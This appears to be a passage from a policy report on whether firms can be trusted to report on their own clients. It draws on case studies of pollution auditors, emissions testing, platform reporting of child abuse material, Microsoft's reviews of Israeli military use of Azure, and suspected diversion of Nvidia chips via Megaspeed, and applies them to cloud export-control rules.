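National rules issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require random assignment too. But the tasks they list for auditors include audits assigned by the company behind a project, and they leave the fee to later guidelines. If companies can assign their own audits, the old conflict of interest could return. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a critique on the legal blog Law and Other Things, warns that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

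### Garages that compete for motorists

The Gujarat experiment made several changes at once, including removing competition for clients, so it can't show how much harm that competition was doing. Vehicle emissions tests are better for this because thousands of garages sell the same test, and some have many more rivals nearby than others. A garage that passes a polluting car pleases its customer but leaves the public breathing the exhaust.

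Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, counted 27 American states that leave emissions testing to many licensed private firms and 11 that run their own facilities. They describe how an inspector can retest a borderline car until it passes, which may be legal, or commit outright fraud, for example by testing a cleaner car in its place or diverting some of the exhaust away from the equipment.

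In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analyzed about 28 million vehicle tests from more than 11,000 facilities in New York State. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, which gave them a direct reason to be lenient. New facilities seemed to use leniency to win their first customers.

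The study is observational. Garages cluster in places that may also have newer or better-kept cars, and controlling for a car's age and type can only partly correct for this. But motorists with more garages to choose from were more likely to leave one that failed them, which makes competition a more convincing explanation. New York also restricts the price of a test, so garages have less room to compete on price and more reason to compete on leniency.

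Records that look honest can also hide fraud. In August 2011 the authorities arrested four New York City inspectors and accused them of issuing more than 7,000 certificates to cars that nobody had tested. Automotive Fleet (2011), a trade magazine, reports that the arrests followed an undercover investigation by the state attorney general and two state agencies.

### Bought passes in Mexico City

In Mexico City, a car that passes its emissions test can be driven every day, while one that fails must normally stay off the road at least one day a week. Oliva (2015), in *Environmental Regulations and Corruption*, estimated that 9.6 percent of car owners paid 20 dollars to get around the rule.

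She had no records of bribes, so she inferred them from the test results. Technicians typically sold a pass by testing a clean car and entering its readings under the dirty car's registration. They could use the same clean car for several customers in a row, so runs of very similar readings from cars of different ages and makes were a sign of cheating. She looked for these runs to find the centres where cheating was rare, then used those centres' results to predict how often each type of car in the city would pass an honest test (explained in Oliva (2012), an earlier version of the paper). She then modelled how owners chose between honest tests and a bribe.

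Suppose that each attempt costs an owner 20 dollars in fees and time, and that a bribe adds 20 dollars to the cost of one attempt and guarantees a pass. A car with an 80 percent chance of passing needs 1.25 attempts on average, which cost 25 dollars, so its owner has no reason to spend 40 on a bribed pass. A car with a 25 percent chance needs four attempts on average, which cost 80 dollars, so the bribe saves its owner 40. At these prices, bribery is cheaper for any car with less than an even chance of passing, and the centres end up certifying the cars that the rule is supposed to keep off the road.

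Repeating an honest test may also get a dirty car through, though more slowly than cheating, because readings vary. Oliva therefore considered a policy that would both eliminate cheating and raise the cost of retests. A cloud customer can similarly take its ownership papers to one provider after another, changing them a little each time.

Officials had already tried to reduce the conflict of interest by having the city's private centres test cars but not repair them. According to the World Bank's *Emission Control* (2012), a note first issued in 2001, the system worked well after earlier problems with evasion. One bribe for every ten owners may have been an improvement, but owners were still paying the people who tested their cars. In June 2016 the government announced new rules against corruption at the centres, three months after the capital's first air quality alert in 13 years (*Mexico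 cracks down on capital's car pollution* (2016)).

### Cloud customers who shop around

Cloud customers can move to a more lenient firm too, so competition probably makes their providers' reports worse. The vehicle tests might overstate the problem, because cloud providers can compete on price instead of leniency. But Gujarat's auditors could set their own prices, and they competed by offering cheap audits along with false readings. A lenient provider is also worth more than a cheap one to a customer that can't get a licence, so the provider can charge extra.

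In the first section's example, silence is profitable for the provider only while the chance of discovery is below 15 percent. Granting half of all licences lowers that threshold to 7.5 percent, but only if the customer is willing to wait for the decision. If a lenient rival has chips available, the customer leaves as soon as the provider mentions a licence, and the threshold goes back up to 15 percent.

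Back-checks at Gujarat's rate of one in five would reach 15 percent only if the checkers recognised the Chinese parent at least three times out of four. That is harder than the colleges' task, because they could put their own instruments in a chimney, whereas someone checking a customer may see the same forged ownership papers that fooled the provider.

More providers also give a disguised customer more chances to find one that will accept it, even if competition corrupts none of them. If each provider independently has a 10 percent chance of accepting such a customer, approaching five gives it a 41 percent chance of success, and approaching twenty gives it an 88 percent chance. Refusals would be useful evidence, since several firms would seldom refuse the same honest customer. But the November rule does not require a provider to report a customer it has refused, so the next provider gets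 no warning.

Fewer and larger providers would have more to lose from a scandal, and Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated markets give auditors better incentives. They add that recent American history shows these incentives are not enough without oversight. Credit rating, for example, is dominated by a handful of agencies. They cite a comparison of ratings that two agencies gave the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

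Some firms do profit from being strict. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured the accuracy of 17 of Gujarat's auditors at plants that had hired them in the ordinary way. Fifteen reported less pollution, on average, than the back-checks found, the worst by about 1.5 standard deviations, but a few were nearly accurate and still had clients. An auditor at the 75th percentile of accuracy earned about 2,800 rupees (12 percent) more per audit than one at the 25th. With so few auditors, this difference could be due to chance.

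Plants that used the more accurate of these two auditors also had about 22 percent fewer costly penalties, such as closure orders. The most likely explanation is that clean plants hired strict auditors to show the board that they had nothing to hide. The head of the board told the researchers that the board knew which auditors were good.

In Gujarat, a few strict auditors survived on their good name, but more than a quarter of all readings still falsely showed compliance under the old system, in which factories paid their auditors. A cloud provider could build the same kind of reputation if export officials handled its customers' licences faster. Honest customers would then have a reason to choose it, and officials could concentrate on customers who chose other providers. But officials would first have to know which providers were accurate, and they couldn't learn that from the providers'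 own reports.

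## Online platforms that must report child abuse material but need not look for it

American online platforms must report any child sexual abuse material they know about. Unlike banks, which must monitor payments, and drug distributors, which must screen orders, they do not have to look for it. The number of reports a platform files therefore depends heavily on whether it chose to search, and officials cannot fine a platform for not searching.

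### A duty that begins with knowledge

The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* requires cloud providers, as well as social networks, to report apparent child abuse material "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of it. Reports go to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. NCMEC is a nonprofit organisation, largely funded by the federal government, that passes the reports on to police. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000 for a first knowing and wilful failure to report, and up to $1 million for later ones. The law does not require providers to monitor customers or to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for the material.

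Actual knowledge is a much narrower standard than the one in American export rules, which may treat a firm as knowing a fact it deliberately avoided learning. A platform can legally choose not to scan its customers' files, and the statute gives it no reason to scan them. Scanning costs money, and every discovery obliges the platform to file a report and preserve the evidence. Many large platforms scan anyway because advertisers and most users want the material gone.

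### When a company's search becomes the government's

A law that ordered platforms to search for child abuse material could make it harder to convict the people the platforms caught, because courts might treat the platforms as government agents. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches by the government or its agents, and courts may exclude evidence from such searches. It does not restrict a company that searches on its own initiative.

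In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that NCMEC, a private organisation, was a governmental entity. In 2013 AOL's software had stopped an email from Walter Ackerman because one attached image had the same hash (a short code computed from a file and used to identify it) as a known abuse image. AOL sent the email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it without a warrant and looked at all four attachments. The court reasoned that Congress had given NCMEC police powers that no private citizen has. It also held that even if NCMEC was not a governmental entity, it had acted as the government's agent.

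The court's reasoning would probably apply to a company that had to search, although the court did not hold that AOL was a government agent and the trial judge had found that it was not. The court relied on *Skinner*, a 1989 Supreme Court case about federal rules that required railways to run some drug tests on their workers and allowed them to run others. The government conceded that the required tests made the railways its agents. The Supreme Court held that the government's encouragement of the optional tests was enough to make the railways its agents for those tests too.

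The Tenth Circuit ultimately ruled against Ackerman in *United States v. Ackerman* (2020). It assumed that the search had violated his rights but admitted the evidence because NCMEC had relied in good faith on a statute. If a new law ordered companies to search, prosecutors could make the same argument in the first cases under it, but the argument would fail once a court had struck the law down.

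A law that ordered cloud providers to inspect their customers' work would run into the same problem, though the risk is smaller for export control than for criminal trials. Courts exclude evidence mainly from criminal trials, so an unlawful search might ruin a smuggler's prosecution without overturning a licence refusal. A Chinese company with no presence in the United States may have no Fourth Amendment rights to invoke. The government could also argue that the searches, like the railway tests the Supreme Court upheld, were reasonable without warrants because they served safety rather than ordinary policing. But a provider that doesn't know which customers are Chinese would have to inspect American ones too, and they could sue.

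Officials would have a stronger legal position if they asked only for business records. The Ackerman judges noted that the Supreme Court has denied protection to records that people share with banks and telephone companies, whereas another appeals court has protected the contents of email. A cloud provider's records of names, owners and chips rented resemble bank records, while a customer's code and data resemble the contents of email. Most of the November 2026 rule depends on business records, but its exemption for recommender systems depends on customers' code and data, which providers don't normally see and which the government would have the most trouble ordering them to collect.

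### Reports by company

Companies filed about 21.2 million of the 21.3 million reports that the CyberTipline received in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. More than 2,000 companies had registered to file reports, but just over 300 filed any, and five of them filed more than three-quarters of the total. NCMEC offers companies a list of over 12 million hashes of known abuse images and videos, and 78 had chosen to use it.

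The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) gives the totals for eight companies and the faults NCMEC found in their reports.

| Company | Reports in 2025 | Main faults |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | nearly 11 million | Many reports on enticement and trafficking too poor for police to pursue |
| TikTok | over 3.6 million | Routinely included material unrelated to child exploitation |
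| Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million | None gave a location or a suspect |
| Snapchat | 752,000 | Police found over 80 percent of those they gave feedback on unusable |
| Discord | nearly 490,000 | Chat logs without the location or account of those involved |
| X.AI | 135,000 | Over 90 percent unusable when first filed |
| Grindr | 111,000 | Only 4 percent gave a location |
| Roblox | 65,000 | Very few on violent groups that target children |

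The totals partly reflect how many users each company has and what they do on its service, so they don't measure how much abuse takes place there. Comparing companies with similar services is more useful. In 2023 Google filed 1.47 million reports and Apple filed 267, although both store photographs for enormous numbers of people. Google checks stored files against lists of known abuse images, but Apple does not do this for photographs in its iCloud storage service.

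Reporting also varies among Amazon's businesses. In Amazon's account of its 2025 reports, Amazon Photos, which checks customers' pictures against known hashes, reported 21,437 images. If each image produced one report, the rest of the company filed only about 700, excluding reports on material collected for AI training. Outside hotlines prompted 595 of those roughly 700 reports. The rest of the company includes Amazon Web Services, the world's largest cloud provider, which mostly learns from outsiders that its customers are storing this kind of content. When a hotline complained about material held by one of its cloud customers, the customer dealt with the matter without further intervention 91 percent of the time.

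Encryption can also stop a company from seeing abuse material. Facebook began encrypting private messages end to end in December 2023, so only the people in a conversation can read them. The number of incidents reported by all companies fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 29.2 million in 2024, according to the NZ Herald, and NCMEC thought Facebook's encryption was the most likely cause. British police recorded 8 percent more image offences in the year to March 2025 than the year before, so the fall in reports is poor evidence that abuse had declined.

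NCMEC's CyberTipline takes reports from the public as well as from companies. Members of the public complained about violent groups on Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, far more often than the company's own reports would suggest. Export officials could similarly compare tips about a cloud provider with its licence applications.

### Apple and the police records

The NSPCC, a British children's charity, asked police forces which online services appeared in their records of child abuse image offences. Apple's services appeared in the records of 337 offences in England and Wales between April 2022 and March 2023, according to figures the charity gave the Guardian in 2024. Apple sent NCMEC 267 reports for the whole world in the calendar year 2023.

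If England and Wales have 3 percent of Apple's users, and offences are equally common among its users elsewhere, the 337 offences would represent about 11,000 worldwide. Apple's reports would amount to 2.4 percent of them. The 3 percent is a guess, but if it were 10 percent, Apple would still have reported only about 8 percent of the offences.

The comparison shows that police find far more abuse material linked to Apple's services than Apple reports. It does not show that Apple broke the reporting law, because that would require proof that Apple knew about the material. It also does not reliably measure how much material goes unreported, because recorded offences and reports count different things. One offence can involve thousands of images, and a police file may mention iCloud only because detectives found a backup there.

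The police count is also rough. In the following year's survey, described in NSPCC's *More than 100 child sexual abuse image crimes being recorded by police* (2025), police searched their files for keywords such as "iCloud" and "iMessage". Only 20 forces supplied usable data, and they identified a service in 7,338 cases, while police in England and Wales recorded 38,685 image offences that year. Police also learn of many offences from NCMEC's reports, so the two records are not independent. A company that reports nothing will appear in fewer police files and look better than it should.

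A regulator could still use police records to decide which companies to examine first. The latest figures, in NSPCC's *We’re calling for tech companies to block child sexual abuse images*, link Snapchat to 4,615 offences in the year to March 2025 and Meta's services to about 2,600. Snapchat made about 160 reports worldwide in 2025 for every British offence linked to it, and Meta made about 4,200. Apple's earlier figures give a ratio of 0.8. The years don't quite match, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

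Apple argues that searching would endanger the privacy of everyone who uses iCloud. In August 2021 it announced NeuralHash, a system that would have compared users' photographs with known abuse images before the photographs were uploaded to iCloud. JURIST's *West Virginia attorney general sues Apple over encryption, child pornography* (2026) reports that opponents argued the system could harm privacy and expand government surveillance. Apple delayed the plan and later dropped it. In 2023 its director of user privacy, Erik Neuenschwander, told a campaign group that scanning everyone's stored files would create new openings for data thieves, and that searching for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

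The surveillance argument is serious, because matching software will look for whatever is on its list, and a government could demand additions. But it doesn't explain all of Apple's conduct. *Tech giants are still making minimal efforts*, from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found that Apple did not track how many complaints of child sexual abuse its users made, which it could do without scanning anyone's files.

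West Virginia sued Apple in February 2026 under consumer protection law. The state Attorney General's Office calls Apple's failure to use available detection technology a choice (*West Virginia Attorney General Sues Apple*). Federal law permits that choice, which may be why the state framed its case around consumers.

### Reports that police cannot use

Even a platform that searches may tell police very little. For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), a Stanford Internet Observatory report, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues interviewed 66 people, including police, prosecutors, defence lawyers, and staff at platforms and NCMEC. They found that two reports can look nearly identical to an officer, though investigating one would find nothing more and investigating the other would uncover a child being abused. They blamed incomplete reports from platforms,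 NCMEC's difficulty modernising its systems quickly, and legal limits on what NCMEC and police may open.

Investigators could follow up almost half of the previous year's reports, according to Newser's *Child Sex Abuse Tip Line May Soon Be Flooded by AI*, an article on the Stanford findings. The others lacked information or concerned an image that people had already reported many times. The researchers suggested that platforms label their reports better. Platforms could also have an employee look at a file before reporting it, because appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that only software has examined.

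In May 2024, a few weeks after the Stanford report, the REPORT Act extended the reporting duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement. It also raised the maximum fines, which had been $150,000 for a first failure and $300,000 for later ones, and made companies keep the evidence for a year instead of 90 days. Trafficking reports rose from 5,976 in the first half of 2024 to 62,891 in the first half of 2025, according to NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call*. Companies had evidently known about many such cases, or could easily have found them, before the law required reports.

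The act did not require providers to include the details that make a report useful, such as the suspect's identity and location, which are still included "at the sole discretion of the provider". In 2025 more than 10 percent of companies' reports did not contain enough information for NCMEC to work out where the offence took place, so it could not send them to a particular police force.

### A million reports about AI training data

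NCMEC received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. In July 2025 the New York Times reported that AI-generated abuse images were flooding the internet, citing NCMEC's count of 485,000 AI-related reports in six months. Amazon had filed 380,000 of them. Amazon told Bloomberg in January 2026 that none of its reports concerned AI-generated images, in a story carried by The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). The reports came from software that checked material gathered from the public web for known abuse images before Amazon trained its models on it.

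Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, attributes part of the confusion to NCMEC's form, which had a single checkbox for generative AI. Companies ticked it for AI-generated images, for users' requests to a chatbot, and for old photographs in training data. Amazon's reports did not include the image or its hash, so NCMEC could not tell which of these Amazon was reporting.

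Most of the reports were also wrong. Amazon (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that its staff had reviewed all 1,098,047 reports and confirmed 4,376, about one in 250. It retracted the rest. Amazon had reported defensively, deliberately setting its software to flag doubtful matches. Even a low error rate could produce this many false reports, because Amazon scanned billions of files and very few contained abuse material. If it scanned two billion, it wrongly flagged about one in 1,800. Software that looked for a few disguised Chinese companies among a cloud provider's many customers would have the same problem.

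Amazon could over-report this material without losing revenue because the files came from web pages, not from paying customers, whereas reporting a cloud customer might lose it revenue. The extra reports burdened NCMEC, which receives money from Amazon and has an Amazon representative on its board. NCMEC still criticised the company publicly, but it told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of the false positives only the week before the Bloomberg story.

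Reports improved after NCMEC named the companies that filed poor ones and Senator Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, demanded explanations from eight companies in April 2026. In August NCMEC told him that all eight had significantly improved, according to the committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Amazon had said in January that it didn't have the information needed for a usable report. It now has people check its matches before it reports them, and it includes the web addresses where the files came from. X.AI refiled its past reports with users' details and locations, and Grindr promised to add locations to about 54,000 of its past reports, so both companies had left out information that they held or could obtain. The inquiry mostly concerned faults in reports that companies had filed, and Apple, which files hardly any,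 was not among the eight.

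## Microsoft's reviews of its Israeli military customer

Amazon's cloud business relies mostly on outside hotlines to learn that its customers are storing abuse material. Microsoft also depended on outsiders in 2025, when it twice reviewed whether the Israeli Ministry of Defense was breaking its terms of service. The first review found no evidence of a breach, but four months later the second led Microsoft to switch off some of the ministry's services.

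### Leaks and protests

In January 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported on leaked ministry records and files from Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* reported that dozens of army units had bought services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, reported that the wartime deals were worth at least $10 million.

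In February, the Associated Press (AP) published figures from inside Microsoft. Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025), in *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, reported that by March 2024 the military was using Microsoft and OpenAI's AI services nearly 200 times as much as before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The data it kept on Microsoft's servers had doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes by July 2024. An Israeli intelligence officer told the AP that the military used Azure to compile, transcribe and translate phone calls and messages gathered through mass surveillance. Microsoft declined to comment. The military said its analysts examined targets independently and that AI made intelligence work more accurate.

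Some Microsoft employees had been campaigning against the contracts since 2024 under the name No Azure for Apartheid. Microsoft fired one organiser, Hossam Nasr, in October 2024 after an unauthorised vigil at its headquarters. *Microsoft Gaza accusations* (Combs, 2025) recounts that several employees interrupted a speech by the company's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, in the spring of 2025.

### The first review

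Microsoft (2025) reported on 15 May that it had carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm for further fact-finding. After interviewing dozens of employees and assessing documents, it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, and no evidence that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's terms of service.

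Microsoft admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines, or see into the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied. Neither limit applied to the surveillance material that the AP had reported, because that was on Azure. Microsoft did not mention in May that it also avoids opening customers' files on Azure, so readers could easily have assumed that the reviewers had looked at them.

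Outsiders could not check the result. *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025) reports that Microsoft did not name the outside firm, publish its report or tell reporters whether the reviewers had consulted the Israeli military. The group No Azure for Apartheid demanded the full report and called Microsoft's statement a publicity stunt.

### Phone calls stored in the Netherlands

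On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two partners reported that Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. The documents suggested that Microsoft servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

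According to the report, the unit's commander had won the support of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at a meeting in 2021, and Microsoft engineers then helped build a separate area of Azure for the unit. Three intelligence sources said the recordings had helped the army plan airstrikes in Gaza. Others said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

Microsoft replied that it had never been aware of the surveillance and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. It said Nadella had attended for only ten minutes and denied that its leaders had supported the project. The Israeli military said it worked with companies under legally supervised agreements and in accordance with international law. After publication, it added that Microsoft was not working and had never worked with it "on the storage or processing of data". This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's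 statement in May that it sold the ministry Azure cloud services.

Nine days after the Guardian's report, Microsoft opened a second review, saying the newspaper had raised "additional and precise allegations". It announced the result on 25 September.

| | First review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Press reports and employees' concerns | The Guardian's report of 6 August |
| Outside help | A law firm Microsoft did not name | The law firm Covington & Burling, with a technical consultancy |
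| Evidence | Interviews with dozens of employees, and documents | Financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages |
| Customer's files | Not mentioned | Not opened |
| Result | No evidence of a breach | Evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report |

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the evidence included the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He said Microsoft had "ceased and disabled" some of the ministry's subscriptions but would continue its cybersecurity work for Israel. He did not say that the reviewers had confirmed mass surveillance, which they could not have done directly without opening the files.

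### Why the first review missed it

One explanation is that Microsoft could not see what its customer was storing. Smith wrote that "we do not access our customers’ content in this type of investigation", and he credited the Guardian's outside sources with information that Microsoft could not reach. He attributed the policy of not accessing content to the company's privacy principles, though the Fourth Amendment did not stop Microsoft from looking. A reviewer can see from billing records that a customer has thousands of terabytes in a Dutch data centre, but not whether they contain phone calls or payroll files.

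This cannot be the whole explanation, because the second review did not open the files either. It found its evidence in Microsoft's own business records, and much of that evidence probably existed in May. The AP had already used internal Microsoft data to report the growth in storage and AI use. It also reported that several Azure subscriptions were tied to Unit 8200, according to a copy of its September story, *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*, on Value the Markets. The second team knew from the Guardian's report which unit and data centre to look at, which must have made the search much easier. But the AP had published the central allegation, that the military was processing mass surveillance data on Azure, three months before the first review cleared the customer.

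The first review may also have relied too heavily on employees close to the military. The Institute for Human Rights and Business' *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* concludes that the review cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least". An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that managers at the Israeli subsidiary had fairly clear indications of what Unit 8200 was storing, and that "you don’t have to be a genius to figure it out". Some of the Microsoft engineers on the project were veterans of the unit.

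Events in 2026 support this explanation. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* reports that Microsoft sent a team to Israel to examine the branch's dealings with the defence establishment, and especially "the reliability of its reporting to global management". In early May, Microsoft announced that the branch's head, Alon Haimovich, would leave at the end of the month. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* links his departure to a claim that local management had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Several managers in the branch's governance department also left.

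The two Israeli news outlets rely largely on unnamed sources, and they disagree about whether Microsoft France took over the branch. Microsoft has not publicly tied Haimovich's departure to the review. Its announcement praised the subsidiary's growth under him, according to The National (2026). But Microsoft later decided to re-examine how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries, which suggests that clearances played some part. An employee who holds one may be unable to tell headquarters what a military customer is doing.

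Even if Israeli staff concealed information, headquarters would still bear some responsibility. The leaked documents describe a meeting with the chief executive, and reviewers outside Israel had access to the storage and billing data. If they had started with those records, they would have had specific questions to ask the Israeli staff.

The third explanation is commercial interest. In internal documents from 2023, Microsoft estimated that the partnership with Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. At $500 million, that would be $100 million a year, or about 0.04 percent of Microsoft's annual revenue of more than $280 billion. Headquarters had little to lose from cutting off one unit, though it had other Israeli business to protect. The Israeli branch had much more at stake. Microsoft had lost Israel's main government cloud contract, Project Nimbus, to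 Google and Amazon in 2021, and Globes reports that Microsoft chose Haimovich partly to keep and expand its government business.

No public document shows anyone softening the first review to protect sales. Microsoft's interests also changed that summer. In July, 60 investors with shares worth $80 million demanded a review of how it monitored customers who misuse its AI. In August, protesters entered Smith's office. Storing the data in Europe also exposed Microsoft to lawsuits and fines there. After the Guardian's report, another finding of no evidence could have cost Microsoft more than the contract was worth. Commercial interest could therefore explain the results of both reviews, which makes that explanation hard to test.

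Microsoft's reliance on its Israeli branch seems the best explanation for the failure, and the rule against opening files made the branch's account harder to check. The commercial motive was strongest in the same branch, so the explanations based on reliance and commercial motive may largely concern the same people.

### The final summary and the customer's departure

Pressure on Microsoft continued after September 2025. In October, Human Rights Watch published a letter from several rights groups (*Israel/Palestine*, 2025) asking Microsoft to suspend all business that contributed to abuses by the Israeli military. Investors discussed the contracts at the annual shareholders' meeting in December, according to Globes. Norway's sovereign wealth fund had announced its vote on a shareholder proposal asking Microsoft to report on the risks of operating in countries with serious human rights concerns.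 In May 2026, the digital rights group EFF and four other organisations asked Microsoft to publish its findings.

In June Microsoft released a short summary, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, but not the law firm's report. The summary leaves the September findings unchanged and does not list the services Microsoft disabled. The ministry had a chance to show that its use of those services complied with the terms, but Microsoft does not say how the ministry responded. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) notes that the summary omits the departures in Israel. The article also cites a Guardian report that investigators had looked into whether Israeli employees felt divided loyalties.

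Microsoft promised better checks before it signs national security contracts, clearer guidance for employees, and reviews of how its policies apply when a project or a political situation changes. It had already opened a channel for employees to report misuse of its technology anonymously. The channel might have brought the problem to headquarters sooner, and it is safer than leaking documents. But the reports go to Microsoft, which decides what to do with them, so a regulator would learn about them only if Microsoft or an employee told it.

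Unit 8200 seems to have moved its recordings before Microsoft's review ended. The Guardian reported that the unit took them out of the Netherlands soon after the newspaper's first story, reportedly to Amazon Web Services (JNS, a news agency, carried the claim). Even a team that tried to open the files in September might therefore have found nothing. Microsoft had announced its review while the customer still controlled the evidence. A regulator could avoid this by ordering the provider to preserve the data before announcing a review.

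Globes reports that defence units have since moved much of their computing to Amazon and Google, whose contracts are believed to make it harder for them to cut off the government. The ministry's contract with Microsoft is up for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly want a smaller one. Microsoft was stricter than its rivals and lost business to them, as happened with New York's garages. However, Unit 8200 reportedly moved its recordings because of a newspaper story, before Microsoft had disabled any services.

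### Enforcing terms of service

Microsoft conducted the reviews to enforce its own terms, not to meet a legal duty to report. It chose the question, the investigators and how much to publish, and no reporting law penalised it for a mistaken answer in May. A provider applying to the Bureau of Industry and Security for a licence can face penalties if its application is false, so it has more reason to investigate properly the first time. It would also have to answer the Bureau's questions, whereas Microsoft could decline to answer the AP's.

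Microsoft knew who was renting its servers, which made its task easier in one respect than that of a provider looking for a disguised Chinese customer. But it struggled to determine how the customer was using them. Under the November 2026 rule, use matters most for the exemption for commercial recommender systems. A provider that relies on its sales staff to confirm that a customer runs such a system could make the same mistake as Microsoft.

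Microsoft's case shows that a rich, experienced provider, with an outside law firm, can announce that it has found no evidence of violations when its own records may already contain some. Officials should therefore give little weight to such an announcement unless the provider says which records it searched and whom it interviewed. A single case can't show how often providers' reviews miss violations, especially one that became known because journalists exposed it.

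Uncovering this case took leaked documents, sources in two organisations and months of work by several newsrooms. Employee protests kept up the pressure, but the facts came from the leaks. Microsoft is a famous company with a large workforce, and its customer was fighting a war that was covered worldwide. A neocloud with a few dozen employees and one big tenant would attract much less attention, and an employee who leaked its records would be easy to identify.

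## Megaspeed and the renting of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents out their computing power. Officials have doubts about the provider itself, whereas Microsoft's reviews concerned a customer's conduct. American authorities suspect Megaspeed of diversion, which means passing exported goods to forbidden people or places, in this case in China. Megaspeed denies this. On 7 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026) reported that investigations in the United States and Singapore were still active and that the authorities had not filed charges.

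### Two years of investigation

Megaspeed was a Chinese gaming company called 7Road International, with ties to state-backed investors, until it changed its name around March 2023 (Cheong, 2026). Nvidia accepted it as a customer that year. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that researches illicit networks, cites press reports that Megaspeed was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with 4.6 billion dollars of imports between 2022 and 2025. If each chip cost 40,000 dollars, including its share of the server, that would be about 115,000 chips, or about 150 times the number of H100s that triggers the November 2026 rule.

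The fullest official account is a joint statement that the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published on 16 November. Commerce noticed suspicious activity while monitoring possible chip diversion, and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, American agents and Singaporean police interviewed the company's chief executive and carried out an end-use check, an on-site inspection of whether exported goods are in the place and put to the use that the exporter declared. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments did not describe the suspicious activity, name any of Megaspeed's customers or give the result of the inspection.

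Insiders or journalists exposed UBS and Microsoft, whereas the Commerce Department says it spotted Megaspeed through its own monitoring. The department was being accused of delaying its chip investigations, so it had reason to stress how early it began. But Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, gave a similar date when two House committees questioned him on 2 December, recalling that American authorities had asked for records about Megaspeed in late 2024, EconoTimes reports.

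In October 2025 The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* described the American inquiry. The newspaper's reporters had visited sites in four countries and found a near-empty office in Singapore. Senator Tom Cotton summarised the article in a letter to the Commerce Department (Cotton (2025)). According to the letter, the chips had travelled through a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company under American sanctions, and American officials had found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. The owner may have meant to send the boxed chips elsewhere, since idle chips earn no rent, but data centres also receive chips before they have the power and cooling to run them. Cotton asked the department to investigate Megaspeed, apparently unaware that it had been investigating the company since the previous year.

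Singapore's police investigated suspected false declarations over server purchases and found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). But they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role, and Singapore barred her from returning. The police are still investigating the company and six other people. According to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026), Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore was concerned with breaches of its own laws.

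A know-your-customer check in 2024 that covered only the list of directors would have missed her. Cheong reports that she left the company in November 2023, when two new directors joined the board. But American agents interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025, and Megaspeed says that she left that August. The Singapore government calls her one of the company's key controllers.

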